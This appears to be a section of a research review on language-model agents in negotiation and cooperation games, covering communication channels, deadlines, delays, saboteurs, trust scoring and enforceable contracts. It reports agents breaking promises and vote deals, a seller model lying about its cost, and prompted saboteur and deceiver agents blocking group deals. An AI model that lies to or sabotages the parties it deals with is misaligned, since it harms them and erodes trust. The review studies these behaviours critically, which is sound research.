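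### Public and private messages

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, compared communication channels in a common-pot game like Madmoun and Lahlou's, but with five agents and no punishments. As in their game, each agent gets 20 tokens a round and the pot grows by 60%, so an agent gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. If everybody contributed everything, each agent would end the round with 32 tokens, but any one of them could earn more by holding back.

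Each group had five copies of one model and played for 20 rounds. Depending on the condition, an agent could send nothing, a private message to one other agent, a public message to everyone, or one of each. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens and, in parentheses, the percentage of choices in which an agent contributed anything.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
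|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 (100) | 16.6 (100) | 20.0 (100) | 19.9 (100) |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 (99.5) | 10.0 (100) | 12.4 (100) | 10.0 (100) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 (97) | 13.5 (98) | 15.1 (100) | 15.1 (100) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 (55.5) | 3.3 (31.5) | 15.0 (99.5) | 18.5 (93) |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 (4.5) | 12.2 (77.5) | 19.0 (95) | 19.0 (95) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0) | 1.2 (15.5) | 5.3 (55.5) | 5.7 (62) |
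| Average | 5.9 (59) | 9.5 (70) | 14.5 (92) | 14.7 (92) |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, which gives the averages of 59%, 70% and 92%. This measure is generous, since GPT-4o counted as cooperating in nearly every round but usually kept half its tokens. The amounts contributed still support the same conclusion, because every model gave more with public messages than with private ones. Adding a private channel to a public one made little difference on average.

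Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms that the group follows, while private messages lead to side deals that nobody can enforce. A public promise also lets each agent know that all the others have seen it, which matters to an agent that will contribute only if the rest do. But agents in the private condition also received fewer messages. If five agents each send one message, each agent reads four when the messages are public, but only one on average when each message goes to a single agent. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of reading fewer messages.

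The researchers conclude from Gemini's result that private messages can be worse than silence. Gemini was the only model whose contributions fell with private messages, and the fall may be due to chance. Gemini agents contributed in 55.5% of their choices in one run of the silent condition and 96% in another. This gap of about 40 points is larger than the 24-point drop the researchers attribute to private messages. They report no measure of variation, and they give the number of trials per condition as five in one place and two to five in another. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with two trials.

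Public talk also gave Qwen more opportunities to lie. The researchers counted a promise as broken when the agent's contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or more than 25%. Qwen broke 33.5% of its promises when all messages were public and 20.3% when it had both public and private channels. It still contributed far more in these conditions than it did without messages.

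### Trading votes for rewards

In other versions of the game, the five agents elected a manager every five rounds. The manager saw what each agent had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target three. Before a vote, candidates could make private offers to individual voters.

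Suppose the job pays 5 extra tokens a round, or 25 over a five-round term, and Ann promises to spend 5 tokens on rewarding Ben if he votes for her. If she does, Ben receives 15 tokens and both gain. But once Ann has won, she can save 5 tokens by breaking her promise. Her only selfish reason to keep it is the prospect of another election. Ben can also promise Ann his vote and then vote for someone else.

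Agents usually broke such deals. Both sides honoured 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%, which leaves about 10% unaccounted for.

Paying the manager made deals more common. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered them, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary of 5 tokens, those rates rose to 23.8 and 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also offered deals, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2, while GPT-4o agents still offered none. These rates probably include more than vote-trading, since several published examples of deal offers propose matching contributions without mentioning a vote. The researchers had not checked their labels for private messages against human judgement.

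The offers seldom led to a change of manager. Groups of identical agents kept their first elected manager in all 27 later elections the researchers recorded, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Votes against the manager were often split among several challengers, so the manager could win without a majority.

### Fewer and shorter messages

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) limited the length or frequency of agents' messages. In one game, three agents repeatedly choose between a private investment, which reliably doubles, and a group investment, which can return more but is shared equally. Some agents had only an ordinary prompt, while others also had advice drawn from theories of teamwork, such as keeping track of what their partners know. The table shows the share of investments that went to the group before and after the limit.

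| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with teamwork advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2% → 0% | 82.9% → 5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% → 0% | 83.1% → 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% → 0% | 3.7% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% → 0% | 56.8% → 83.1% |

With a tight limit on messages, cooperation fell in five of the eight comparisons, stayed at zero in two and rose in one, although Chen and colleagues write that it dropped in all four models. The falls for Llama and for Claude with teamwork advice are very large, and so is the rise for Qwen. Such a limit can evidently sharply reduce cooperation, but not in every model.

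The limit did not have the same effect on trade. In another of their games, each agent can make one shape cheaply but has orders for other shapes, so it needs to trade. When messages were limited, agents accepted a larger share of one another's offers in six of eight comparisons. This may be because a trade offer already contains its terms. The same was true of offers in the two-party negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where removing words lowered agreement only from 98.9% to 96.4%. A plan to invest in the group doesn't come with such an offer, so agents have to explain it in words.

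More talk would not always help either. In one failed run of the investment game, the agents understood one another and agreed not to cooperate. They told each other that they were all choosing the private investment because they did not want to risk its reliable return on the group.

### What agents know before they talk

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied limits on what agents could tell each other separately from limits on what they knew at the start. It tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

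In their two-party bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value haggle over one item. The agents know only their own number, or also that a mutually profitable price exists, or both exact numbers. They have two, four or six messages in total, and the last one can only accept or reject. The researchers score a deal by

4 × seller's gain × buyer's gain ÷ (total gain)².

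If the cost is 40 and the value is 80, a price of 60 scores 1, a price of 75 scores 0.44, and no deal scores 0.

When both agents knew the exact numbers, allowing more messages made the deals much more even. GPT-6 Sol's average score among completed deals rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. With only two messages, the first agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it can ask for nearly everything if it knows the other's limit. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they moved first and 0.4% when the buyer did. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%.

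Allowing six messages would not make fully selfish and rational agents divide the gain more evenly, because the agent that starts also makes the last possible offer, in the fifth message. Grok 4.7 came close to this prediction: its sellers still got 98.7% of the gain when they started. GPT-5.1 also used the deadline. It made a fifth-message offer in 17 of 30 negotiations with exact information, compared with 5 of 30 when the agents knew only that a deal was possible. In 13 of those 17, it asked for more than in its previous proposal.

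Extra information had mixed effects when the number of messages stayed the same. With four messages, exact numbers raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, exact numbers raised the overall score, which counts failed talks as zero, for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

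Haggling over one price can only divide the surplus, so Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents trade goods. Suppose Ann has spare timber and Ben has spare stone. Ann values a unit of timber at 45 and a unit of stone at 55, while Ben values them at 95 and 5. If they swap two timber for two stone, Ann gains 20 and Ben gains 180, for a total of 200. If Ann gives only one timber for the two stone, she gains 65 and Ben gains 85. The total falls to 150, but Ann is better off and Ben still has reason to accept. Ann can be confident of that only if she knows Ben's exact values. If she knows only that he prefers timber, she can find the two-for-two swap but can't tell how little timber he would accept.

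Revealing exact values instead of rankings lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, and these agents made more counteroffers like Ann's. It raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%, because they found better trades. With ten goods to exchange instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models. Good trades are harder to find with ten goods, so detailed information is more useful.

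Longer conversations partly made up for missing information. Extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew each other's values too. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern, although this test used only six markets.

The one game with more than two parties had no conversation, so it isolates the effect of information. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price to an auction, which paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Showing everyone the exact values and costs, instead of only their order, lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. For example,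 a buyer who values an item at 80 and a seller whose cost is 40 could both gain from trading, but they miss the deal if the buyer bids 55 and the seller asks for 65.

Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation in which a seller lied about its cost. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. Neither knew the other's number. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted privately that this would give it a profit of 2.6, then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its notes, the buyer treated the claim as evidence of a higher cost. The seller later rejected 26 as well, and both lost a profitable deal. A buyer that could see the seller's cost would have known the claim was false, but a single conversation does not show how often better information prevents such lies. The paper does not measure how often agents made false claims.

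### Deadlines on a clock

Agents that bargain well with a limited number of messages can fail when they have a time limit instead. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, gave pairs of agents four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this rule but had no clock.

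Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT, closed 4% of their deals when they learned the time limit only at the start. They closed 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining, and 98% to 100% when they had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit.

When agents with a time limit failed to reach a deal, it was probably because they kept holding out for better terms. The countdown mainly made them more willing to accept an offer, and their offers were about as good with it as without it. A lack of turns alone does not explain the failures. These agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and 99% of the negotiations limited to five messages ended in a deal.

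A repeated note to act with urgency, which did not state the time left, led this model to close more deals than an exact countdown did. Telling the model to work out the remaining time for itself raised its closing rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for a countdown in the same set of runs. But the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5 mini's rate, from 16.3% to 14.3%.

Sehgal and colleagues tested ten model configurations, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five. GPT-4.1 improved from 44.7% to 72%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off stayed near 31%. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B closed almost no deals because its reasoning used up the available time. Several other models closed too few deals, with or without the countdown, to show whether it had an effect.

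### Slow reactions

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) studied delays between two agents in a prisoner's dilemma that ran continuously for 60 seconds. Each second, an agent could cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. The agents did not exchange messages in words. The delay was the time before an agent's change of action took effect and became visible to the other.

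Suppose the delay is five seconds and both agents are cooperating. When Ann's defection takes effect, Ben sees it immediately, but his response takes another five seconds. Ann earns 5 points a second instead of 3 during that time, so she gains at least 10 extra points. With no delay, Ben could respond within about a second, and she would gain only around 2.

Pairs of GPT-5 mini agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents cooperated less as the delay rose from zero to 5 or 10 seconds. At 15 or 20 seconds, mutual cooperation partly recovered. Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell, while the share of time in which both agents defected hardly changed.

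Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to a weaker threat of retaliation. In one trial with a five-second delay, an agent chose to defect after writing of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience". Once the partner does retaliate, the two can start repeatedly exploiting each other. The researchers argue that very long delays make defection even more tempting but also slow these exchanges, so agents spend more of the time cooperating. Cooperation fell and rose in a similar way with a simple program that usually copied its partner's last action and otherwise became more likely to defect as the delay grew.

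The fall in cooperation is easier to believe than the recovery. Experiments with people also suggest that slower reactions make cooperation harder. The recovery, however, might have been produced by either of two features of the design. The researchers scored only the last 20 seconds of each one-minute trial, and a 20-second delay leaves time for little more than one defection and one response. An agent's record of past actions also covered only the last 15 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, its own defection had dropped out of the record by the time it saw the retaliation. The researchers also ran only ten trials per delay and instructed every agent to be highly agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious.

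### Talking without keeping to a shared plan

Agents can miss the best deal even when they have enough time and messages. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested two agents that shared a limited supply of resources over four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both made their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing.

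The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in pairs. In the games with the most conflict, talking raised the joint reward from 18% to 63% of the maximum. But the pairs found the best joint plan in only 33% of those rounds, compared with 70% of rounds where their goals were fully compatible.

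For example, suppose there are 10 units of timber. Ann's project takes 6 units and is worth 60, while Ben's takes 4 and is worth 50 each time he completes it. The best plan gives Ann 6 units and Ben 4, for a total value of 110.

- They may split the timber equally because it seems fair. Ann then can't finish her project, and the total is 50. Agents asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds had a suboptimal result.
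- Having earned 50, they may repeat the same split in the next round. Pairs did this after 29% of the poor results that they could have improved on.
- They may agree on 6 and 4, after which Ben recalculates and buys 8 to complete his project twice. Together they have asked for 14 units, so both get nothing. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which demand exceeded supply.
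- They may have no history together to build on. GPT-5 mini and Qwen did worse when one agent's memory of earlier rounds was wiped, although Sonnet did slightly better.

Pairs that failed by asking for too much often recovered, earning something in 83% of the following rounds. Agents found it harder to improve on a moderately successful round because they had less reason to change their plan.

Yao and colleagues then showed both agents all of each other's projects before they talked. They tested this with only one pairing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen, in 120 games. Equal splits with poor results fell from 5% of rounds to 1.7%, and the joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But the pairs found the best plan no more often than before (50%, compared with 52.9%). They repeated 46.7% of their poor plans, up from 23.1%, and the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

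Better information therefore corrected misunderstandings about what the other side needed, but it did not make agents revise a mediocre plan or carry out a good one. The researchers attribute the abandoned agreements mainly to agents losing track of what they had said. Some agents did work out a new allocation without referring to their own proposal. But others dropped an agreed plan once they noticed an option with a higher payoff for themselves, which looks more like defection than a failure to understand.

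## What can one hostile or greedy party do to a negotiation?

One hostile party can block a deal when the rules allow only one refusal and another party is holding out for better terms. A greedy party can take more for itself, but its demands may leave the others too little for them to accept a deal. In the most detailed recent experiment, agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but many still voted in ways that let the sabotage succeed.

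### Greed and sabotage in the six-party game

The first results are dated, since they come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the instructions of one or two parties in their six-party game and left the rest open to compromise. The researchers told a greedy party to get as high a score as possible, though it still preferred an acceptable deal to none. They offered a saboteur 150 points if the talks failed, when no deal could give it more than 100. They also told the saboteur to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose and others might support. In one version they named the target, and in the other the saboteur chose. The other parties did not know about the change.

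| Change to the game | Agreement among at least five parties | Agreement among all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Greedy Green Alliance | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy governor and workers' union | 65% | 15% |
| Greedy Eventix | 27% | 9% |
| Saboteur that chose its own target | 63% | – |
| Saboteur with a named target | 58% | – |

With about 20 games per row, only the drop under a greedy Eventix is too large to be explained by chance. A greedy Eventix does the most damage because it writes the final proposal.

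The saboteur's effect may have little to do with what it said. In the ordinary game, a deal can pass even if it doesn't satisfy one of the parties without a veto. With a saboteur, it has to satisfy all five other parties. If the Green Alliance is the saboteur, only 32 deals can pass, according to the published score sheets, down from the usual 55. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran the game without a saboteur but with higher minimum scores, so that only 30 deals could pass. Agreement was 65%, about the same as with the saboteur.

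Two transcripts show how greed can lead to either a failed negotiation or a lopsided deal. In one, the other parties had conceded onshore buildings and environmental improvements to a greedy Green Alliance, and these concessions gave it the full 100 points. Eventix calculated that the emerging deal would give it only 44 points, 11 below its minimum. It made up the difference by asking for a larger grant and lower compensation to the neighbouring cities. But that proposal was worth only 54 points to the ministry, whose minimum was 65, so the ministry would have vetoed it.

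In the other transcript, Eventix proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself and counted on the 10-point bonus for unanimity. All five other parties would have accepted, according to their score sheets. The greedy party's demand for stronger environmental measures raised the group's total. Compared with the same deal with weaker measures, the Green Alliance gained 30 points and the ministry 5, while Eventix lost 7 and the governor 8.

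The attempt to isolate one party had some success. When the researchers named a target, Eventix's proposals, including the final deal, gave that party a lower score on average. Abdelnabi and colleagues judged from the transcripts that the attack worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as Eventix and the ministry, because the three then formed a powerful coalition. When the saboteur chose its own target, other agents often noticed that its proposals were out of line and sided with the majority.

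### A saboteur at every meeting

The saboteur has a real vote in TASMAN, the five-party game that Sarker and colleagues built for their 2026 study. A delivery company, a city transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board negotiate over projects such as kerbside freight depots. The same parties play 20 games in a row, with new private scores each time. Each game lasts up to 15 rounds, and a deal needs four votes to pass.

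The aviation board is the saboteur. It has plausible public preferences, but its walk-away value is above 100, so it does best when the talks fail. Its prompt includes a warning that the others will stop listening if it constantly blocks proposals, and that its vote matters only when it changes the result.

In the main setting, two of the four honest parties are hard bargainers, prompted to reject by default any deal that barely beats their walk-away value. The other two are deal-makers, who should accept a deal if it clears that value and includes one or two of their favourite options. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three deal-makers. Every game contains at least seven deals that all four honest parties should accept.

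If the saboteur always votes no, the honest parties have to be unanimous, because the four-vote rule allows only one refusal. Every condition included a saboteur, so the results don't show how many more deals the honest parties would have reached without one.

### Agreements worse than no deal

Before testing trust, Sarker and colleagues counted the agreements in the main setting that were worth less to a party than its walk-away value. The last column below shows an honest party's average gain over its walk-away value, counting failed talks as zero.

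| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements below a party's walk-away value | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 17.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 7.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 7.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 8.6 |

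The third column appears to be a share of the agreements, not of all games, since 67.8% matches 135 of GPT-5.4-Mini's 199 agreements. On that reading, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal acceptable to every honest party in 32% of games without reasoning, compared with 81.5% with reasoning. The non-reasoning agents almost always reached agreement despite the saboteur, but gained less than a third as much as the reasoning agents. For Grok, switching reasoning off raised the agreement rate by 25 percentage points and left the average gain about the same.

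*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts any agreement as a violation when no deal should be made. In the two-party supply-chain talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a model's capability determined how reliably it avoided contracts that left it worse off than no deal.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok with reasoning, which respected their walk-away values but still failed many games, leaving room for improvement. The findings about trust therefore describe the models that did worst against the saboteur.

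### Three ways of scoring trust

After each game, every honest party gives each of the others a private trust score between 0 and 1. Scores start at 0.5. Agents get no transcript of earlier games, so these scores are all they remember about each other when the next game begins. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores.

In the first, a beta reputation system, the model counts good and bad acts and a program does the arithmetic. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is a good act. Raising a new objection without explanation, after the others have met the old one, is a bad act. Rejecting an offer is not bad in itself. The formula is

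trust = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2).

Six good and two bad observations give a score of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7. With no observations, the score is 1/2. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a few early events from pushing the score to an extreme.

TASMAN updates more slowly than this example suggests, because the program scales each game's counts to add up to one. Six good acts and two bad ones in a first game count as 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.75/3, or 0.58. The program also multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 after each game, so old behaviour gradually counts for less. A party that kept the same three-to-one record would reach 0.7 after about 15 games.

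The second method gives the model a rubric with five measures of obstruction:

- how often the party helped to reject a deal that failed by a single vote
- how little support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected deals that most others accepted
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.

The model sets the weight of each measure. In the third method, free-form assessment, it also sets the criteria. Gemini and Grok put about three-quarters of the weight on consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% on obstruction.

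Under both methods, the new score is 70% of the old score plus 30% of the rating for the latest game. A party that starts at 0.5 and earns a rating of 0.2 drops to 0.41.

### How quickly the agents found the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count an honest party as having detected the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than it trusts any other party. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest Gemini and Grok agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and method.

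No method was best for both models. Across all 20 games, Gemini did best with its own criteria (about 98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%). Grok did best with the rubric (95.5% to 97.4%) and worst with its own criteria (75% to 89%). The beta system stayed between 89.5% and 95.4% for both, so it is the safer choice for an untested model.

A saboteur can pass for an ordinary stubborn negotiator. Hard bargainers often saw steady refusal as a sign that a party was predictable and reliable, while deal-makers saw it as unwillingness to cooperate. In one free-form condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, and its deal-makers gave it 0.31.

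Votes probably helped to expose it, because talk alone can reveal very little. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied Werewolf, a party game without bargaining in which a village tries to find hidden enemies. When they secretly gave one villager the enemy's goal, the village won much less often. That villager's private reasoning changed clearly, but its public messages barely changed.

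### The trust–agreement gap

Some agents received only their trust scores, while others also received advice on using them. According to this advice, a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and waiting for a distrusted blocker to agree could leave an agent worse off than settling. Proposers were advised to assume they would not get such a party's vote and to satisfy everyone else.

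Trust scores alone never produced a statistically significant rise in agreement. With advice added, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than that of agents without trust scores in all six comparisons. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 68.5%, was in the second setting. Gemini gained up to 16 points in that setting but showed no measurable gain in the main one.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the trust–agreement gap:

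gap = the best agreement rate the model could reach with the trust it has formed − the rate it does reach.

Nobody can measure the first term directly, because that would require trying every possible instruction on how to use the scores. But an experiment can give a lower bound, because the gap is at least as large as the improvement from any instruction that does better. A better instruction may still exist even if the one tested fails to help.

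To find such a bound, the researchers saved the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice, then replayed the games with those scores and added the advice. The table gives the agreement rates in the second setting.

| Trust method | Scores only | Same scores with advice | Lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
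| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |

In the main setting, the bounds were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

Part of the 30.5-point difference only offsets a drop, because agents with beta scores and no advice agreed 10 points less often than agents with no scores at all. The advice might also help just by encouraging agents to settle. Sarker and colleagues tested this by giving agents the advice with all trust scores fixed at 0.5. The replayed scores beat this control by 12.5 to 17 points, so accurate trust scores do matter. Their average lead over random scores was smaller, at 6 to 10.5 points in the second setting.

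### Why knowing is not enough

Suppose an honest hard bargainer has a walk-away value of 62 and receives an offer worth 77. The other three honest parties accept, and the saboteur refuses. If the hard bargainer accepts, the deal passes and it gains 15 points over walking away. If it refuses in the hope of a deal worth 92, it does better on average only if its chance of getting that deal is more than even, because it gets 62 if the deal fails.

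Many failed games in the main setting included a near miss of this kind, in which one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that suited every honest party. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The holdout had usually identified the saboteur, but only in 0.8% of cases did it recognise in its private reasoning that its own vote was decisive. One Gemini agent expected the saboteur to refuse and concluded that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote", although that vote could decide the result once the saboteur had refused.

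Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less from advice. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of its decisive refusals, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

The hard bargainers' role prompts included instructions to give no weight to time pressure or repeated offers, so an agent that held out too long was partly following instructions. Agents prompted to be less stubborn might need less help from trust scores.

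### Is the weak point the rule or the voters?

A lower threshold would have made sabotage harder, because the saboteur and one holdout could not block a deal that needed only three votes. But three parties could then impose a deal on the other two, as Ali's proposers did to a minority under majority rule. Sarker and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so its effect remains untested.

The differences between models suggest that agreement depends on how the voters behave. Under the same rule and with the same role prompts, DeepSeek agents reached agreement in 94.5% of games, almost always without accepting a bad deal. DeepSeek's hard bargainers rejected 58% of the proposals that beat their walk-away values, compared with 72% for Gemini's and 81% for Grok's. Each saboteur ran on the same model as the agents it targeted, so DeepSeek's saboteur may also have been less effective. That seems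 unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points in agreement rates, since swapping the Grok and Gemini saboteurs changed average agreement by at most 6.5 points.

When a group can succeed only if everyone cooperates, one deceptive agent can guarantee that it fails. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested this with Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt, which rewards stag hunters only if all four hunt stag. One agent always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, so the group could never succeed, however well the others reasoned. The other three chose stag 98% of the time in the first round. This fell to 43% in the second round and was still 38% in the fifth, although hunting hare would have earned them a safe 3 points. Models that switched to hare for good averaged 2.42 points a round, while those that tended to keep hunting stag averaged 0.45. Their persistence didn't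 benefit the deceiver either, who would have received 3 points whatever the others did.

A general warning about saboteurs can backfire. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked groups of small Qwen3 models to settle on a number that none of them had a stake in. Mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest. With real saboteurs present, the talks mostly ran out of time and rarely ended on an invalid number. Some of that stalling may come from a line in the prompt that told honest agents every agent had to propose the same number. A saboteur can prevent that forever, so agents that took the line literally would have kept waiting.

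## Do contracts, mediators and reputations secure cooperation?

Language-model agents cooperate far more when a program enforces their agreements, when a trusted mediator acts for them, or when they can avoid partners with a bad record. Each solution depends on conditions that many negotiations lack, and none guarantees fair terms. Most experiments on contracts had only two parties.

### How a penalty makes cooperation stable

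In the prisoner's dilemma between two fishing fleets, each fleet gains by breaking its promise to limit its catch, because nobody enforces the promise. Suppose they sign a contract that lets a port authority fine any fleet that overfishes. The table shows what one fleet earns.

| The fleet's choice | Other fleet keeps to the limit | Other fleet overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 3 | 0 |
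| Overfish, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Overfish, fine of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Overfish, fine of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A fine of 1.5 is too small, because a fleet still gains 0.5 by cheating when the other keeps to the limit. Once the fine exceeds 2, a fleet earns more by keeping to the limit whatever the other does, so mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. Both fleets then earn 3, and neither pays the fine. If the authority catches only half of the cheating, the fine has to exceed 4, because a fleet that cheats pays only half the fine on average.

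The fleets also have to sign. If the contract takes effect only if both sign, a fleet that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing, so the fleets can still end up with 1 each.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write useful contracts for themselves. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game, and in the main experiment both players ran on the same model.

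The players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares and pay one chip of that square's colour for each square they enter. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but they can break these promises. Every agent was prompted to be selfish.

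Both players could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, neither could on another 20, and only Red could on the remaining 40. Without a contract, none of the six models ever found a deal on these 40 unequal boards that left both players better off than if they had not interacted.

Suppose Red can finish alone in six steps, for 70 points, while Blue needs Red to pay for one step. If Red does so for nothing, Red's score falls to 65 and Blue's rises from 0 to 75. If Blue pays for one of Red's steps in return, both score 70 and Red gains nothing. Red gains only if Blue pays for two steps, which gives Red 75 and Blue 65, but Red must then find a new route across two blue squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to plan a contract and a new route at the same time, so they settle for one-for-one exchanges.

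Part of the problem was that nothing enforced the players' promises. When players could instead swap chips on the spot, still without a contract, both ended up better off on 20% of the unequal boards.

The researchers then gave the agents up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before the game. They tested three forms:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree on which squares each will pay for. Another model, Qwen3-235B, turns the agreement into a structured record, and both players must accept it. A program then makes each payment automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores zero.
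- **Squares, in ordinary language.** The players negotiate the same kind of deal, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. Qwen3-235B rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
- **Points, in code.** Each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. A program transfers them at the end.

The table shows the two players' combined score as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all boards.

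| Model | No contract | Squares, in code | Squares, in ordinary language | Points, in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 88 | 76 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91 | 93 | 79 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 | 96 | 77 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84 | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 90 | 81 | 69 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52 | 82 | 60 | 53 |
| Average | 77 | 89 | 75 | 78 |

Only the coded contracts over squares clearly raised the average, and nearly all of that gain came from the three models that had done worst without a contract. Most models played each board once under each condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

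Enforcement could also protect an agent from an unreliable partner. In a smaller test, Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 on boards where neither could finish alone. Without a contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 and averaged 3.2. With a coded contract over squares, Qwen's average rose to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5, so Qwen also did better when it had to keep its promises.

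### Why some contracts failed

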